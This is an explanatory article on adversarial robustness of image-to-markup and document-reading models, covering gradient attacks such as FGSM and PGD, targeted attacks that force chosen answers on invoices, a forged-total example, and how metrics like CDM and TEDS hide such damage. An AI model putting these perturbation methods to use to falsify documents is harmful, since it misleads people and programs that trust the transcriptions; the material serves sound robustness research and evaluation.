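# Adversarial robustness of image-to-markup and structured-output generation models

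## What does an image-to-markup model do, and what is an attack on one?

An image-to-markup model is a neural network that takes an image and generates text in a formal language that another program can render, parse or run. The image may show a formula, a scanned page, a chart or a computer screen, and the output may be LaTeX (the typesetting language of most mathematical papers), Markdown, HTML, JSON or a call to a software tool. Libraries use these models to make scanned pages searchable, and companies use them to move the contents of invoices and forms into databases.

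An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to the input image to damage or control the output. It can be too small for a person to see. Most research on such perturbations is about image classifiers, which return one label per image, and there are few experiments on image-to-markup models. Much of the evidence therefore comes from related systems, such as speech recognisers, image captioners and models that answer questions about documents, and it applies only partly to image-to-markup models.

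### The task

Deng, Kanervisto and colleagues (2017), in *Image-to-Markup Generation with Coarse-to-Fine Attention*, defined the task using an image x, a sequence of markup tokens y = (y₁, …, yₙ), and a function, compile, that turns markup into an image. A token is the smallest unit of text the model emits. The compile function is the typesetting program for LaTeX and a browser for HTML. The model receives only x and must produce markup ŷ for which compile(ŷ) looks like x, so in effect it learns the reverse of compile.

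The markup for the fraction with a − b on top and 2 underneath is `\frac{a-b}{2}`, which splits into nine tokens: `\frac`, `{`, `a`, `-`, `b`, `}`, `{`, `2`, `}`.

The compile function is many-to-one. The strings `{a-b \over 2}` and `\frac{a-b}2` yield the same picture as `\frac{a-b}{2}`, so a model can return text that differs from the reference and still be right. Deng and colleagues therefore compared rendered pictures as well as strings, and their best model reproduced the source picture for 77% of the test formulas. *Skeletonization-Based Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision Language Model's Mathematical Text Recognition* (2026), a direct attack on formula reading, had to allow for several hundred LaTeX variants for a set of 40 equation images.

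### How the model writes

The network has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each of which summarises one region. In the model of Deng and colleagues, a convolutional network produces the grid, and a recurrent network (one that carries a memory along a sequence) then runs along each row, which helps capture the symbols' relative positions. Removing this second step lowered the share of matching pictures from 77% to 54%. The decoder then writes the text one token at a time. At each step it weighs the cells of the grid (a mechanism called attention), combines the result with a memory of what it has already written, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

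The probability of a whole string is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

*Teaching Machines to Code* (Singh, 2018) adds two special tokens to the LaTeX vocabulary, one for the beginning of a sequence and one for its end. Decoding starts from the first and runs until the model emits the second, so the model's predictions also determine the length of the output. The example formula takes ten steps, nine for the visible tokens and one for the end-of-sequence token.

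The simplest way to choose tokens is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and never revises it. Suppose that after the prefix `\frac{a` the decoder gives `-` a probability of 0.97 and `+` a probability of 0.02. Greedy decoding writes `-`, and step five starts from `\frac{a-`. Beam search instead keeps several of the best partial strings at each step. Deng and colleagues kept five, and Singh kept ten.

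Training works a little differently from use. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WeVisDoc*, a page reader from Tencent, give the usual loss, which for a single image comes to

L(θ, x, y) = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x)

where θ stands for the model's weights and the prefix y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁ always comes from the correct answer, whatever the model would have written by itself. This is teacher forcing. It makes training fast and gives a loss with a gradient. An attacker can use the same loss, because the quantities that users care about, such as the number of characters they would have to correct, usually have no gradient. The loss is then a surrogate for the task loss, and the two can come apart: once the model has written a wrong `+` at step four, its real fifth step starts from a prefix that the teacher-forced calculation never looked at.

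An image-to-markup model predicts each token from both the image and the tokens before it. Deng and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. On LaTeX, a language model that saw no image reached 5.22, and the full model, which did see the image, reached about 1.1. The text-only figure is low because LaTeX is so regular that previous tokens narrow the choice to a handful. For example, an opening brace must eventually be closed. If an attack causes a wrong token, the decoder's reliance on previous tokens may help it recover or may lead to more errors.

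### From single formulas to whole pages

The formula model of Deng and colleagues first appeared in 2016, along with a public collection of 103,556 formulas from real papers. According to Yu and colleagues, Donut, Pix2Struct and Nougat then extended the idea to business documents, screenshots and scientific pages. Later, MinerU2.5 and PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 were designed to analyse the page layout first and then read each region at high resolution. DeepSeek-OCR was built to explore compressing the visual information, and DeepSeek-OCR 2 to explore reordering it by meaning. Researchers have since tested attacks on both the DeepSeek-OCR and MinerU2.5 families. Yu and colleagues' own model, WeVisDoc, outputs a page as one sequence, with text in Markdown, formulas in LaTeX and tables in HTML.

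The models of late 2026 are small and accurate. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a reader with 0.8 billion parameters that produces either that same mixture or strict JSON, with a position and a category for every region. It can also fill a JSON template with fields from a document, for use in an accounting program, for example. *TexOCR* (2026) aims to produce page-level LaTeX that compiles, and treats failed compilation as a separate type of error. On OmniDocBench v1.6, a benchmark of 1,651 varied pages, OvisOCR3 scores 96.74 and Xiaomi's reader scores 96.83, according to *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026). These are developers' own figures, and differences of a tenth of a point mean little. Readers such as GLM-OCR and PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 score only about 85 on Wild-OmniDocBench, a companion set of pages that are in rougher condition but have not been altered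 by an attacker.

Hugging Face's *OCR* (2026), a list that the model-hosting company reviewed in September 2026, shows 2.9 million downloads for chandra-ocr-2, 2.7 million for Baidu's Unlimited-OCR, 2 million for GLM-OCR and close to a million for DeepSeek-OCR-2. More models have been released since, including PaddlePaddle's *PaddleOCR-VL-1.8*, which comes with a few lines of Python that save a page as JSON and Markdown. Daniel van Strien of Hugging Face ran eight OCR models on 850 old pages, and the newest cost less than $0.10 per 1,000 pages, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI 模型大幅降低古籍数字化成本*. At that price few people will check the output by eye. Van Strien also found that some of the models produced text for blank pages or repeated text endlessly. The baseline for any attack is the clean output, meaning the model's output for an unperturbed image, and it already contains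 mistakes.

### How much the attacker may change

Write the attacked image as x′ = x + δ, where δ is the perturbation. Without a limit on δ the attacker could simply paste in another picture, so experiments fix a perturbation budget ε. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the usual ways to measure the size of a change, two of which matter most here:

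- The l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any one pixel value. Ordinary images store brightness in 256 levels, from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every pixel by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range, and puts no limit on how many pixels move.
- The l2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It limits the total, and the attacker may spread it thin or spend it all in one place.

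The choice between l2 and l-infinity matters for markup because an l2 budget can allow a change to the formula itself. Suppose the example formula fills a greyscale image of 256 by 64 pixels, one of the sizes that Deng and colleagues used, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Changing all 16,384 pixels by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of about 4. Turning just 16 white pixels black gives an l2 norm of exactly 4, and 16 pixels are roughly enough to draw a short vertical stroke through the minus sign. The picture then shows a plus, so a model that writes `+` has read it correctly. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 rules out the stroke because no pixel can change by more than that amount.

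Carlini and Wagner caution that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. Documents are probably a difficult case, because faint noise that would be invisible in the texture of a photograph can show as a grey haze on blank paper.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes that tiny changes can fool a classifier because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a unit in the network sums all the pixels, each multiplied by a weight, and the average size of the weights is m. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by ε · m · (number of pixels). For the 256-by-64 image with ε = 8/255, that is about 514m, even though nobody would notice the changes. Random noise of the same strength does far less damage because its effects on the sum mostly cancel.

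### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker, who lacks the weights, can build the perturbation on another model and hope it also works on the victim, which is called transfer. The attacker can also send images to the victim and learn from its outputs. In the strictest version of this approach, the string-only attack, those outputs contain only the decoded text.

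In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attack models that answer questions about invoices. They acknowledge that assuming white-box access may seem unrealistic, but defend it as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve. The assumption is more realistic for page readers than it seems, because anyone can download the weights of the popular ones. An attacker who correctly guesses which model a company runs has most of what a white-box attack needs, but still doesn't know the company's prompt, its image processing or any further training.

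An untargeted attack succeeds if the output becomes wrong in any way, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the output equals or contains what the attacker chose. With a ten-label classifier, nine labels satisfy the untargeted attacker and one satisfies the targeted attacker. The difference is much larger with markup, because a vocabulary of 500 tokens allows about 10²⁷ ten-token strings. Nearly all of them are wrong readings of the example formula, but a targeted attacker may want exactly `\frac{a+b}{2}`.

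### Computing the perturbation

Goodfellow and colleagues turned their explanation into a recipe, the fast gradient sign method. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets its two versions side by side:

untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, t))

Here y is the correct output and t is the output the attacker wants. The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by the full budget. The untargeted version steps toward higher loss on y, and the targeted version steps toward lower loss on t. Each version needs only one backward pass through the network.

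One large step trusts the gradient further than it deserves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the untargeted update is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)) )

where xₖ is the image after k steps and α the step size. The projection Π returns any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the edge of the budget. In practice it also keeps brightness between 0 and 255, so white paper can only get darker. For a targeted attack, t replaces y and the plus sign becomes a minus. On Pix2Struct, for example, Pintore and colleagues used 20 steps of 2 levels each with a budget of 8. Without the projection a pixel could have drifted by 40.

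In the same experiments, Pintore and colleagues rounded pixel values to whole grey levels after every step, because image files store only whole levels and saving the file could otherwise have erased part of the attack. The victim models also resize and normalise an image before processing it, so the team had to rebuild those operations in a form that gradients can pass through. They then tested the saved files on unmodified copies of the models.

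Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better. Their networks classified handwritten digits and small photographs. There is less reason to expect similar results when the output is a string, because its loss is a sum over many dependent steps. When Pintore and colleagues attacked Donut, the ordinary training loss stopped improving before the model gave the answers they wanted, and they had to design another loss.

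### What changes when the output is a string

A classifier makes one choice, and an untargeted attack on it succeeds if it pushes the image across the boundary between the correct label and all the others. Greedy decoding of the example formula makes ten choices in a row, each with its own boundaries, and after the first step those boundaries depend on the tokens the model has already written. If a perturbation changes the first token from `\frac` to `a`, all later choices depend on that wrong token. The decoder may then write `-b` and stop, which leaves a three-token output without the denominator.

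A perturbation can also cross a boundary without doing harm. If it moves the model from `\frac{a-b}{2}` to `{a-b \over 2}`, nearly every step of the output changes, but every pixel of the rendered formula stays the same. A change in the text is therefore a poor test of an attack's success. So is an error in the text if the clean output was already wrong, as it was for over a fifth of the formulas in the test by Deng and colleagues.

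Long outputs make untargeted attacks easier, because one wrong token is enough for the attack to succeed. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* notes that full pages can run to thousands of tokens. A model that got each token right with probability 0.999, independently of the rest, would copy a 2,000-token page without error only about one time in seven. Length makes it harder for a targeted attacker to dictate a whole page, since every token must match the attacker's chosen output.

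Finally, a program consumes the result, and it detects only some errors. Dropping one brace from the example gives `\frac{a-b{2}`, which fails to compile, so somebody may check it. Changing the minus to a plus gives `\frac{a+b}{2}`, which is valid, in the sense that it parses and renders, but doesn't match the image.

Such an error on an invoice could cost money. Pintore and colleagues took 1,000 invoice images with five questions each and tried to force a chosen answer to one of the questions. They succeeded nearly every time against Pix2Struct with a budget of 8 grey levels, and just under 80% of the time against Donut with a budget of 32. Both models were fine-tuned to answer questions about documents, so neither was an image-to-markup model in the sense used here. The forced answers were stock phrases such as "No Answer" and "Unclear". The researchers expect the method to extend to any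 string, including an amount of money, but they did not test an amount. They note that new protocols let AI agents start payments, so a misread invoice could lead to a transfer that no person has checked. For a model that reads a page into a JSON template, the equivalent would be a total of 7,250.00 where the paper shows 1,250.00. The record would still be well-formed, and a program would catch the wrong digit only if it also added up the line items.

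The flipped sign in the formula is harder to notice. With a = 10 and b = 4, the printed expression equals 3 and the transcribed one equals 7, and anyone who searches the transcribed paper, recomputes its results or trains a model on it will be using the wrong expression. The mistake also wouldn't look like sabotage, because Deng and colleagues found that their model, with no attacker present, typically kept the structure of an expression and got one or two symbols wrong.

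## How is robustness measured when the output is structured?

A researcher can't score an attack on markup by checking whether the output changed, because more than one string can be correct. For example, `\frac{a}{b}` and `{a \over b}` produce the same fraction. Changing `x^{2}+1` to `x^{3}+1` alters only one character but gives a different polynomial. Most text-based metrics assign the larger error to the first pair, so the choice of metric can decide whether an attack appears to have worked.

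### Comparing strings

The strictest measure is exact match, which is 1 if the output is identical to the reference (the correct markup supplied with the test set) and 0 otherwise. Both pairs above score 0, the same score that random text would get.

Levenshtein distance, also called edit distance, measures the degree of error as the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. The distance is 1 for the wrong exponent and 9 for the two fractions, each 11 characters long. Dividing by the length of the reference gives the character error rate (CER), which is 14% for the wrong exponent and 82% for the correct fraction.

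CER has no upper limit, because a model can insert any amount of text. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a page on which DeepSeek-OCR wrote 7,775 characters before the attack and 27,411 after it. The two outputs are at least 19,636 edits apart, so the CER measured against the clean output is over 250%. A few pages like this can dominate an average. Many benchmarks therefore divide the edit distance by the length of the longer string, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. But *Infinity Parser* (2025) divides by the target's length and calls the result "normalized edit distance", so figures under that name are not always comparable.

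BLEU comes from machine translation. For n from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of the output's n-token runs that also occur in the reference. Then

BLEU = BP · exp( ¼ Σₙ log pₙ )

where BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. If any pₙ is zero the whole score is zero, which happens easily with short formulas. Neither of the two examples shares a run of four tokens with its reference, so BLEU gives the correct fraction and the wrong exponent the same score of 0. With longer formulas the main trouble is writing style. Deng and colleagues scored their best model at 58.41 out of 100 against the LaTeX that scientists had originally written, and at 87.73 against a normalised version of the same LaTeX.

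The normaliser parses each formula into a tree and prints it back in a fixed form, for example with superscripts and subscripts always in the same order. This removes some of the ambiguity but can't remove all of it, because LaTeX has too many synonyms to list (such as `\le` and `\leq`) and extension packages keep adding more.

TF-IDF cosine similarity comes from document search. It represents each string as a vector with one entry per term, equal to the term's count multiplied by a weight that is higher for rarer terms. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the terms are single tokens, their order has no effect. `\frac{a}{b}` and `\frac{b}{a}` contain the same tokens the same number of times, so their similarity is 1, although one is the reciprocal of the other.

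The table compares these measures, and three others that need a renderer, on the two examples. The cosine uses token counts without the rarity weights.

| Measure | `\frac{a}{b}` read as `{a \over b}` (correct) | `x^{2}+1` read as `x^{3}+1` (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Levenshtein distance | 9 | 1 |
| Character error rate | 82% | 14% |
| BLEU | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine of token counts | 0.81 | 0.86 |
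| Rendered images match | yes | no |
| CDM | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Compiles | yes | yes |

Text metrics can also rank a wrong reading above a correct one on real model output. *Image Over Text* (2024), by researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives an example. The reference for (x+y)+z=x+(y+z) used `\left(` and `\right)` for its brackets. A model that read the formula correctly but wrote plain brackets got a BLEU score of 0.449 and an edit distance of 0.571. Another prediction misread a z as a 2 but stayed closer to the reference's style, and it scored better on both metrics.

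### Comparing what the markup produces

The alternative is to compile the output and compare the rendered results. When Deng and colleagues compared images of formulas, they found that the LaTeX renderer often shifted identical expressions by several pixels, so they counted a mismatch only when the misalignment was at least 5 pixels wide. Each formula still either matches or fails. Pixel comparisons that give partial credit don't help much, because one extra character shifts the rest of the formula out of alignment.

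The Shanghai researchers designed Character Detection Matching (CDM) to give partial credit. It works in four steps:

1. Render the predicted formula and the reference, with every token in its own colour, and use the colours to find the box that each token occupies.
2. Pair the boxes of one image with those of the other, choosing the pairing with the lowest total cost. The cost depends on whether the tokens are the same, how far apart they are and how their order in the source compares.
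3. Discard pairs whose characters differ, and pairs whose positions don't fit a common shift and scaling. The position check separates 2³ from 3².
4. Compute CDM = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of surviving pairs, FP the number of predicted characters without a partner and FN the number of reference characters without one.

For the wrong exponent, three of four visible characters match, so CDM is 6/8 = 0.75. The team had GPT-4 rewrite each of 50 formulas in five ways and checked by hand that the rendered images stayed the same. All 250 versions scored 1 on CDM, while their BLEU scores varied widely. Annotators who compared the two scores on 1,008 predictions preferred CDM for 64% and found both acceptable for another 32%. However, they compared CDM only with BLEU, which is a weak baseline. CDM also ignores some differences in lettering style that carry meaning in mathematics,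 such as the difference between an ordinary BF and a Fraktur one.

A larger problem for robustness work is that CDM counts all characters equally. In a formula with 50 visible characters, changing a minus to a plus still leaves CDM at 0.98. Mathpix, a commercial reader, averaged 0.948 on one set of formulas, but only 21% of its outputs were perfect, and many of the others lacked only a final comma or full stop. The average doesn't distinguish these omissions from wrong signs. A companion figure, the share of formulas with a CDM of exactly 1, is too strict about minor errors, since a missing full stop counts as much as a wrong sign.

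For tables the standard measure is the tree-edit-distance-based similarity, TEDS, which Zhong, ShafieiBavani and Jimeno Yepes (2019), in *Image-based table recognition*, introduced. An HTML table is a tree, in which the table contains a head and a body, these contain rows, and the rows contain cells. Inserting or deleting a node costs 1. Replacing one cell with another costs 1 if they span different numbers of rows or columns, and otherwise costs the normalised edit distance between their texts. With |T| for the number of nodes,

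TEDS(T₁, T₂) = 1 − EditDist(T₁, T₂) / max(|T₁|, |T₂|)

Zhong and colleagues proposed TEDS to replace an older score based on pairs of neighbouring cells. In one example, they pushed most of the header cells down out of their row, and the older score stayed at 80.3% while TEDS fell to 34.9%. In another, they changed characters at random with 10% probability, which turned 10.07 into 1a.07. The older score fell to 19.1%, while TEDS stayed at 93.2%.

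TEDS is designed to penalize small text errors mildly, so that a slightly flawed reading scores better than a useless one. This also hides the damage an attacker is most likely to want. Suppose an invoice table has five rows and four columns, giving 28 nodes, and an attack changes a total from 1,250.00 to 7,250.00. One of the eight characters in that cell is wrong, so TEDS is 1 − 0.125/28, or 0.996. TEDS-S, a variant that scores only the table's structure, stays at 1.

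The compile rate, or parse rate, is the share of outputs that are valid, and it is the easiest measure to automate. It doesn't measure correctness, as the last row of the table shows, and even an empty file usually parses. The baseline is again the rate without an attack. On 23,757 clean test formulas, the share of outputs that rendered ranged from 94.8% for the open-source reader Texify to 99.7% for UniMERNet, according to *Image Over Text*. When syntax errors were also counted, 13.8% of the outputs of pix2tex, another open-source formula reader, had faults. CDM gives 0 to any output that won't render, so a missing closing command and a completely wrong formula get the same score. Reporting the compile rate alongside CDM helps distinguish rendering failures from wrong formulas.

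Another approach is to check specific facts instead of measuring similarity. *Infinity Parser* describes olmOCR-Bench as checking simple, machine-verifiable statements about each page, like unit tests in software. A test that the total reads 1,250.00 would catch the forged invoice that scores 0.996 on TEDS. But somebody has to write down the right facts beforehand.

### Scoring a whole page

Page readers mix text, formulas and tables, so a benchmark has to combine several measures. OmniDocBench is the usual choice, and its designers wrote in *OmniDocBench* (2024) that edit distance and BLEU can't fairly assess languages like LaTeX and HTML. In the current version, 1.6, the evaluator converts each output to Markdown and pairs its text blocks, formulas and tables one-to-one with those of the reference. According to *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), it then computes the normalised edit distance for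 text, CDM for formulas, TEDS and TEDS-S for tables, and a separate edit distance for the order of the blocks. *P2TPO* (2026) gives the overall score as

Overall = (100/3) · [ (1 − E_text) + CDM + TEDS ]

where E_text is the text edit distance. Reading order doesn't enter the sum. Since the evaluator pairs blocks before it compares them, an attack that shuffled the paragraphs of a contract could leave the overall score nearly unchanged. Nor does the score show how many whole blocks disappeared from a page.

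The choice of averaging method can also change the result. Suppose an attack ruins the only formula on one page and leaves all nine formulas on another page intact. The average over formulas is 0.9, and the average over pages is 0.5. *MDPBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, scores by page because a few formulas or tables could otherwise determine a whole language's score. It describes OmniDocBench as scoring by element. The figures in *P2TPO* are page averages from the same evaluator, which also produces averages over all elements. The difference between a clean score and an attacked score is meaningless if one is averaged by page and the other by element.

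The pairing step causes errors of its own. *Falcon Perception* (2026) reports that the step penalises some valid formulas, and attributes part of its model's low table score to ambiguities in TEDS. The team had a motive to find fault with the benchmark, since their model trailed its rivals. Still, these errors matter for attacks, because an evaluator's error cancels out between clean and attacked runs only if the attack leaves the output's formatting unchanged.

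### From a distance to a robustness figure

All the measures so far compare two strings, or the things they produce. Robustness is about how bad the result can get when an attacker chooses the image. Write f(x) for the text the model decodes from image x, and ℓ for a task loss such as 1 − CDM. For N images with references yᵢ, the worst-case loss within a budget is

R(ε) = (1/N) Σᵢ max ℓ( f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ ), with the maximum over all δ of size at most ε

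An attack gives only a lower bound on R(ε) because it cannot try every δ. If the attack fails, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor. An upper bound requires a mathematical proof.

The attack success rate replaces the average with a count, namely the share of images for which the loss reaches a threshold τ. The choice of τ can matter more than the choice of attack. In *Skeletonization-Based Adversarial Perturbations*, the formula-reading attack, the researchers counted a success whenever the cosine similarity to the clean output fell below 1, and reported rates up to 98%. Sun and colleagues required the output to be non-empty and its similarity ratio to the clean output to be 0.05 or less, and had no successes on nine pages. Their ratio is

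ρ(a, b) = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

where M is the total length of the matching blocks of text and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the strings. The page that grew to 27,411 characters, most of it repetition, had a ratio of 0.0571. It came from a separate demonstration, but under the formal rule it would have counted as a failure. The gap between 98% and 0% therefore says little about which model is more robust.

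Plotting the success rate against the threshold avoids this, because readers can pick the level of damage they care about. Sun and colleagues did so for their nine pages. A second plot, of success against ε, shows how large a perturbation the attack needs. This curve should never fall, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. If it falls, the search has failed somewhere, and the rates at the other budgets are suspect too.

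*When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (Han, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar curve for an attacker who can alter only the strokes of a visible watermark, with the budget measured as the share of the page those strokes cover. Against InternVL2.5, a general model that answered questions about documents, the success rate rose from 23% with 2% of the page covered to 78% with 10%. Ordinary watermarks of the same size also did more harm as they grew, from 3% to 14%, so the curve should be shown alongside this unoptimised baseline.

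A robustness figure also needs the clean score, because a model that reads badly to begin with has less accuracy to lose. The usual measure is the attacked loss minus the clean loss on the same pages. *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026) tests models on physically degraded copies of benchmark pages, with no attacker involved. It reports a model's scores on these copies only after reproducing its official scores on the original pages, because a setup error could otherwise be mistaken for a loss of robustness.

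### Ground truth or clean output?

An attacked output can be compared with the reference or with the model's own clean output. The first comparison measures error and the second measures instability. Levenshtein distance d obeys the triangle inequality, which ties the two together:

| d(f(x′), y) − d(f(x), y) | ≤ d(f(x′), f(x))

If the clean output of a page has 40 errors and an attack changes that output by 30 edits, the attacked output has between 10 and 70 errors. The attack may have nearly doubled the errors or removed most of them, and comparing the two outputs doesn't show which.

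Instability is still worth measuring because it needs no reference, so an attacker can compute it for any document. Sun and colleagues use it to guide their search, but for the final scores they compare the output with OmniDocBench's reference.

In their question-answering experiments, Han and colleagues measured attack success only on questions that the model had answered correctly on the clean page. For Qwen2.5-VL, that left 5,081 of 5,349 questions. An AI judge gave each answer one of six labels, and the attack succeeded if the answer was wrong, off-topic or missing. Partly correct and uncertain answers stayed in the total as failed attacks. Counting only items that the model first got right works for short answers and would work for single formulas. It doesn't work for whole pages, because models transcribe hardly any page of several thousand characters perfectly even without an attack,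 so the drop in score is a better measure there.

Targeted attacks need another criterion because the clean output may already be very close to the target. If a page has 4,000 characters and the attacker wants to change one digit, the clean output and the target have a similarity ratio of 0.99975. With a success threshold of 0.95, the attack would count as successful before it began. Sun and colleagues therefore require the remaining distance to the target to fall to 5% of its starting value, which for a one-digit change means matching the target almost perfectly. They also plan to report how often the chosen field takes the chosen value. That rate is easier to interpret, provided the rest of the page is also compared with the clean output.

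Results should include at least one measure that the attack does not optimise, because an attack can take advantage of any weakness in its objective. For example, if the attack minimises TF-IDF similarity to the clean output, replacing every `(` with `\left(` improves its score although the formula looks the same. *Skeletonization-Based Adversarial Perturbations* used cosine similarity both to guide the attack and to report its results, but the researchers also judged by hand whether the meaning of each formula had changed. Sun and colleagues guide their attack with ρ and score it with Levenshtein distance, which is only a partial safeguard because a harmless change of style worsens both. Adding CDM, TEDS or a comparison of rendered pages would solve this problem.

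### Whether a person would notice

A robustness test should measure changes to the input as well as the output, because the result means little if the attacker visibly changed the document. The first check is the norm of the change, which should be computed on the file the model received. Sun and colleagues save each image as a JPEG before the model reads it, and warn that compression can push the largest pixel change above the limit ε.

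The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the average size of the change in decibels:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

where RMSE is the root-mean-square change per pixel in grey levels. A higher value means a smaller change. For an image of given size PSNR depends only on the l2 norm, and it has the same defect. In the 256-by-64 formula image described earlier, a haze of 8 levels over every pixel and a black stroke through the minus sign both give a PSNR of 30.1 dB.

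The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows in the two images and averages the results, giving 1 for identical images. It was designed for photographs and behaves differently on document pages. If random changes of up to 8 levels are applied to a pure white patch, half the pixels stay the same because they can't get any brighter, and the patch scores about 0.79 with the usual SSIM constants. The same noise on photographic texture with a standard deviation of 45 levels scores about 0.98. An SSIM threshold taken from work on photographs could therefore reject document attacks that few readers would notice, or be uninformative on a page mostly covered by text.

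Judging whether a page still reads the same requires human readers. Han and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to rate 200 pages each, with every page shown in one of four versions and the labels hidden. The volunteers found all the original text readable in 99.2% of ratings for clean pages, 98.4% for pages with an ordinary watermark, and 97.9% and 97.6% for pages with the two adversarial watermarks. Each percentage is based on 750 ratings. In a related set of attacks, the average PSNR was only 22 to 23 dB, which indicates a large change to the image, yet the change barely affected reading.

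The trial has limits, most of which the team acknowledges. Volunteers said whether they could read the text, but they weren't asked to transcribe it or to say whether the watermark looked suspicious. The trial also used only pages from the attacks on the two question-answering models, and none from the attack on MinerU2.5, the only image-to-markup model in the experiments.

### Controls

A model's output can change even without an attack, so the first control is to submit the same clean image several times and measure how much the output varies. This gives the noise floor. Greedy decoding should return the same text every time, but small numerical differences between runs can change the choice between nearly tied tokens, and a hosted service may pick tokens at random. *Skeletonization-Based Adversarial Perturbations* reports that 28% of ChatGPT's outputs changed in meaning when the formula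 images were unaltered, compared with 70% when they were attacked. Without the clean run, all 70% might have been attributed to the attack. The average cosine similarity for the unaltered images was 0.99, so that measure would have missed the changes in meaning almost entirely.

The second control is random noise of equal size, which shows whether the attacker's choice of direction matters. The noise should match the attack in more than ε, because noise that rarely reaches the limit has a smaller l2 norm than an attack that pushes every pixel to it. Han and colleagues confined their noise to the same watermark strokes as the attack and matched its root-mean-square strength. On Qwen2.5-VL, the success rate was 4% for the ordinary watermark, 5% for the noise and 97% for the attack. On InternVL2.5, the rates were 9%, 8% and 72%. This is strong evidence that the optimisation made the attack succeed,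 though both were document question-answering models.

MinerU2.5 had reported text edit distances of 0.055 on clean pages, 0.064 with an ordinary watermark and 0.839 with the adversarial one. That experiment had no noise control, but noise is unlikely to explain a gap that wide because it had little effect on the other two models.

Sun and colleagues allow up to 181 queries per page and keep the best image they find, so comparing that image with a single draw of random noise would favor the attack. A fairer control would use an equal number of random draws and keep the one that produces the worst output.

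JPEG compression and blur are the third kind of control. If saving a clean page as a JPEG already changes its transcription, part of the attack's apparent effect comes from the file format. Sun and colleagues plan to run both, along with ten repeated clean queries and ordinary noise. They also plan two destructive tests, a blank white page and noise of 64 levels, to show what the measures look like when reading fails completely. They had not finished any of these runs when they published, so they have no measured noise floor to compare with their examples of looping and truncated text. They require a non-empty output for a success and report the share of empty outputs separately, so that a crashed decoder doesn't count as a successful attack.

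### How many pages are enough

Sun and colleagues' result of no successes in nine trials sounds like evidence of a robust model, but it is compatible with a fairly effective attack. If the true success rate is p and the pages are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)⁹. The upper end of an exact 95% interval is the value of p at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/9) ≈ 0.34

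An attack that works on a third of all pages could therefore fail on nine pages in a row without extraordinary luck. Bringing the upper end of the 95% confidence interval below 5% would take 72 pages without a successful attack, and bringing it below 1% would take 368. The team describes the nine pages as an incomplete pilot and claims no general success rate.

High rates from small samples are also uncertain, though usually less so. The formula-image attack's 98% is 39 of 40 images, which gives an exact confidence interval of 87% to 99.9%. The lenient threshold is a bigger reason for caution about this result than the number of images.

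These formulas assume independent trials. Several questions about one page share the same perturbation, and pages from one book share a typeface and layout, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated pages. Han and colleagues accounted for the shared perturbation by resampling whole pages 10,000 times, keeping each page's questions together. For MinerU2.5, where each page counts once, text edit distance was 0.775 higher than with an ordinary watermark, and the same resampling method gave a 95% interval of 0.758 to 0.791.

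## How does an untargeted attack find a damaging perturbation?

An untargeted attacker looks for the image within the perturbation budget whose transcription has the highest task loss. Decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so a small change to the pixels usually leaves the text unchanged, and when the text does change, it changes abruptly. The gradient of the task loss is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search. An attacker who has the model's weights must instead optimise a smoother quantity and hope that the task loss rises with it.

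### Raising the training loss

The usual substitute is the loss that the developers used to train the model. If y is the correct markup, the attacker solves

max − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x + δ), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

typically with PGD. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, give the same objective for vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. Under teacher forcing every prefix comes from y, so one forward pass yields all the terms of the sum and one backward pass yields the gradient. The model writes no text of its own during the search.

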